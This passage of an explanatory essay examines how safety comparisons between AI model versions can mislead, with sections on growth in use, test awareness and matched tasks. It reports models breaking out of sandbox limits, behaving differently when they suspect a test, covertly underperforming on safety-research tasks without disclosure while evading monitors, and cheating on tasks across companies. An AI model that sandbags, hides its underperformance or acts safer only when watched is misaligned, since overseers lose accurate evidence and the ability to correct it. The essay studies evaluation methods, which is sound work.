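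The same report shows how comparison with earlier models can become weaker evidence. Anthropic reasons that its earlier models weren't good enough at concealment to hide dangerous goals across a huge number of conversations, so warning signs would have appeared if they had such goals, and none did. This suggests that Anthropic's training methods don't tend to produce such goals, and that a new model trained in much the same way probably lacks them too. But the gap in capability between Mythos Preview and its predecessor was larger than between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before. The argument gets weaker with larger jumps in capability, which is when developers most need evidence about the new model.

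### Fewer errors per request, more errors in total

Wider use can raise total harm even if a system becomes no more capable. If the pharmacy's new system is so cheap and quick that the chain handles 40,000 requests in the time the old process took for 10,000, it makes 100 harmful errors instead of 40. To keep the total at 40, it would have to make only 10 errors per 10,000 requests, which is the careful pharmacist's rate.

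Whether the 100 errors are an increase for society depends on what would otherwise have happened to the other 30,000 requests. If other pharmacies would have filled them with 40 errors per 10,000, they would have made 120 errors, so the new system reduces the total from 160 to 100. If nobody would have filled them, the new system adds 60 errors but also nearly 30,000 correctly filled prescriptions. With the weights used earlier for correct prescriptions and harmful errors, the new system scores 9,900 on the 40,000 requests, while the current process has a negative score.

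A higher total number of errors may be worth accepting when the errors are ordinary, but it is much harder to justify for irreversible disasters that affect people who gain nothing from the system. If a system's risk of such a disaster per use falls by 10 per cent with each release while its use grows by 50 per cent, then after twelve releases the risk per use is down by almost three quarters, but the expected number of disasters is about 37 times as high.

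Developers often make new models cheaper and faster, which encourages this growth. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a lower price than the previous versions and responses up to 30 per cent faster. The EU's benchmark test wouldn't detect a rise in use. But Samwald and colleagues list the number of users as a source of risk, so a company that expected a large rise might have to consider it under the third test.

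### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that a test measures the old and new models in the same way. If it does, some of the latest results look decisive. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 broke out of the intended limits of a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

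But Mythos 5.2 is also more likely to notice that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators examined the models' internal workings and found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before release, and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases.

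A model can look safer than an earlier one just because it suspects more often that it is being tested. Suppose two models both misbehave in 10 per cent of runs when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. If the older one suspects a test in 32 per cent of test runs and the newer one in 43 per cent, the older will misbehave in 6.8 per cent of test runs and the newer in 5.7 per cent. The newer model looks 16 per cent safer, although the two would behave identically in real use. A similar model that suspected a test in 96 per cent of test runs would misbehave in only 0.4 per cent.

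Awareness of being tested could explain part or all of the fall from 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent. If Mythos 5.2 were otherwise just like Mythos 5, and awareness prevented all misbehaviour in 43 per cent of runs, the rate would fall only to about 22 per cent, so most of the improvement would have to be real. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in 96 per cent of runs, the rate would fall to about 1.6 per cent, and none of the improvement would have to be real. However, neither awareness figure comes from the sandbox test, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. The improvement is probably at least partly real, but these figures don't show how much of it will carry over to ordinary use.

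Awareness of being tested could also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake might take liberties that it would avoid in real work. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Anthropic tells its models that they may say when they suspect a test but should behave as if the consequences could be real. If they consistently behaved that way, awareness wouldn't affect comparisons, so measuring that consistency is more important than estimating the effect.

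### Matched tasks and tests across companies

One way to measure consistency is to give a model the same work in two settings. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, but only about 10 per cent when OpenAI presented it as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

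Matching the tasks makes this strong evidence, because a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. It found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but couldn't identify the exact cause.

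The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap, so a developer that tested the new model only for faults seen in the old one would have had no reason to look for this problem. Comparing the two models on capabilities research alone wouldn't have revealed it either. Matched tasks can reveal such a fault only if someone thinks of the two settings to compare.

Outside testers can at least run the same scenarios on every company's models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

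| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash, but ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that compared its models only with its own earlier ones could report a large improvement and still be far behind what a competitor had achieved. The tracker measures cheating, so a good score doesn't rule out a fault like the one OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra. A model with a low rate can also cause many incidents if it is used enough. If the rates in the tracker held in ordinary use, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 800,000 times in 100 million tasks, which is more than Grok 4.7 would in a million tasks.
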